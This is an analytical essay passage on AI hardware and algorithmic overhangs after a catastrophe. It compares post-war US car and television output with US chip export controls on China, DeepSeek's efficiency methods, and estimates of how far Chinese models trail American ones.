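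Television sets sold after the war did not show a much better picture. Broadcasters kept the industry's 1941 standard of 525 lines. RCA, the leading manufacturer, sold a popular set in 1946 that was much cheaper than its most expensive 1939 model but had a smaller screen, ten inches instead of twelve. Cameras improved far more. With military funding, RCA had developed a camera tube called the image orthicon, which was about a hundred times as sensitive to light as earlier tubes. Broadcasters could now show evening sports and no longer had to put performers under extremely hot lights.

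Television also shows that an industry may be slow to use what it has learned. In February 1946 the government replaced the 18 pre-war channels with 13, partly because the armed forces needed some of the frequencies. Only five channels kept their old frequency, so most stations had to change their equipment. RCA demonstrated fully electronic colour television the same month, but Americans could not buy a set that used the eventual colour standard until 1954.

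What leapt was output, and even that took time.

| Year | Cars made in the US | Television sets made in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3.8 million | A few thousand |
| 1946 | 2.1 million | 6,500 |
| 1947 | 3.6 million | 179,000 |
| 1948 | 3.9 million | 975,000 |
| 1949 | 5.1 million | 3.0 million |
| 1950 | 6.7 million | 7.5 million |

Car production did not pass its 1941 level until 1948. By 1950 it was about 75% higher than in 1941, because families had saved money during the war and their cars were old. Television was a new product with almost no earlier trend to return to, so its rise is weak evidence of how technologies catch up after an interruption.

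The kept tooling let manufacturers quickly return to their previous quality, much as stored model weights would let AI developers do after a catastrophe. Manufacturers then concentrated on volume before they improved the product. The comparison is limited because additional copies of an AI model can do research, while millions of additional cars did not help engineers design better ones. A boom in output that was harmless in the car industry could therefore speed up improvement in AI.

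The war also left American industry undamaged, and factories had more machinery and more trained workers in 1945 than in 1941. AI developers would restart with less than they had before if a catastrophe destroyed fabs and data centres.

### The export controls on China

In AI, the closest observed equivalent to a loss of hardware is the chip shortage that the United States has imposed on Chinese developers. The US government barred exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted H100 but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. The government banned H800 exports to China as well in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, which was much weaker for training. The government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and permitted it again that July.

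The US loosened its controls more substantially at the end of 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the government began reviewing individual applications in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. This time Beijing limited the imports, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) dates the first deliveries to August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

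By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. The US government was also tightening other rules, and Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports new controls intended to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

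The chips in Hong Kong are close to a hardware overhang. They are finished, no one is using them to develop AI, and their intended users could install them within months if both governments agreed. They accumulated because one government allowed the sale and another held up the delivery. A natural disaster would be unlikely to produce such a stockpile, because it would normally disrupt the factory, the shipping and the customer at once.

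### What Chinese developers changed in their methods

DeepSeek adapted its models to the H800's main weakness, slow communication between chips. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. The rest belong to specialised parts of the network, called experts, that are active only for some tokens. This greatly reduces computation, but the experts are spread across many chips, which have to exchange data for every token.

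DeepSeek's engineers reduced that traffic by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, and scheduled transfers so that most took place during other calculations. They stored many numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which halves the memory and traffic for those numbers.

Other changes made models cheaper to run. While a model writes, it stores information about every earlier token for its attention mechanism to use. DeepSeek compressed this store by 93% in DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, compared with its previous model. In DeepSeek-V3.2, it then reduced the number of earlier tokens that the attention mechanism considers in full.

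Ordinary attention compares each token in a text of n tokens with all the tokens before it, which takes about n²/2 comparisons. Comparing each token with no more than m selected earlier tokens takes at most n × m. For a text of 128,000 tokens and an m of 2,048, that is about 260 million comparisons instead of 8.2 billion, about 31 times fewer. The real saving is smaller because a lighter component still has to scan the whole text to select the tokens.

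In Osmonbekov (2026), *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, the semiconductor analyst Brendan Burke attributes such methods to the shortage of chips. He argues that Chinese laboratories looked for an efficient form of attention because they had less compute, while American ones at first used more compute on an inefficient one. This is plausible and agrees with Barnett's finding that many useful innovations need little compute to develop, but it doesn't show that scarcity speeds up progress as a whole. Researchers at Google, who had plenty of chips, did much of the early work on mixture-of-experts models. With more hardware, Chinese developers might have found the same methods, along with others that need large experiments.

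DeepSeek has described its shortage of advanced chips as a handicap. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on these chips, not a lack of money. The technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 attributes the model's narrower world knowledge, compared with leading closed models, to less training compute.

Some of these inventions would also add little to an algorithmic overhang. A workaround for slow connections is less useful on chips with fast ones, though compressed attention remains useful on any hardware. After a catastrophe, survivors would probably produce a similar mix of general improvements and workarounds for their remaining equipment.

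### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary with the measure and the month.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

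Other estimates compare scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put China's performance 10% to 15% behind over the preceding year, 9% behind in May 2026 and 6% behind in June. A Stanford report that Osmonbekov cites put Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's early in the year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave a gap of around 3% in October. These percentages are hard to compare with one another or convert into months, because a few points on a test can represent a small improvement or a very difficult one.

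The standing of Chinese models also changes quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July but ninth by September, after several American companies had released new models. In late November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. He cited export controls, Chinese chips and software that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another.

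If effective compute at the American frontier grows 12-fold a year, as in an earlier example, a Chinese lag of seven months means having about a quarter of the leader's effective compute. According to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites, the United States has 74% of the world's compute. That leaves 26% for all other countries, so China has at most about a third as much as the United States. The difference in hardware is therefore enough to explain a lag of roughly several months, without assuming that scarcity has made Chinese researchers much better or much worse at finding new methods. However, national totals are a poor guide to the size of the largest single training run, and Chinese companies also use chips in other countries.

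### Whether better chips brought faster gains

The overhang argument implies that Chinese progress should have accelerated once better chips arrived. So far there is no sign that it did. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure fell from above 10% to 6% before the first H200 deliveries in August. Kimi K3 lost its high ranking in the weeks after those deliveries, and the warning about a widening gap came three months later.

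This is a very weak test. Installing thousands of chips and training a new model on them takes months, so models that benefited from the H200 may not be out yet. A delivery of 10,000 chips is also modest for a large internet company, which needs many of its chips to serve customers. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong reached Chinese developers all at once, that would be a much stronger test.

The controls also never stopped Chinese AI development, so no large backlog of untested methods built up. Chinese developers kept the chips they had but struggled to obtain more, so their situation is closest to one in which a war destroys fabs but spares data centres. Their experience supports the expectation that progress continues under such a shortage, but it is not evidence of what would follow a complete halt.

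Chinese companies had some protection that the victims of a catastrophe would lack. They saw the restrictions coming or had time to react to each new one. DeepSeek's parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first controls took effect. Smugglers brought more chips into the country, companies rented others in foreign data centres, and Chinese factories increased chip production. A sudden war would leave no time to stockpile, and if it destroyed fabs and data centres in many countries, companies would find few foreign chips to smuggle or rent.

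Chinese developers also learned from American developers, who kept making progress. They could read foreign research and see from American models which capabilities were possible. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of buying subscriptions to American models in bulk and training on the output. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

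tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. They want to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, and the measured lag in months cannot answer that. The division matters just as much after a catastrophe. If only one region lost its chips, its developers could follow the rest of the world as Chinese developers have done. If the damage were worldwide, they would have no leader to follow.
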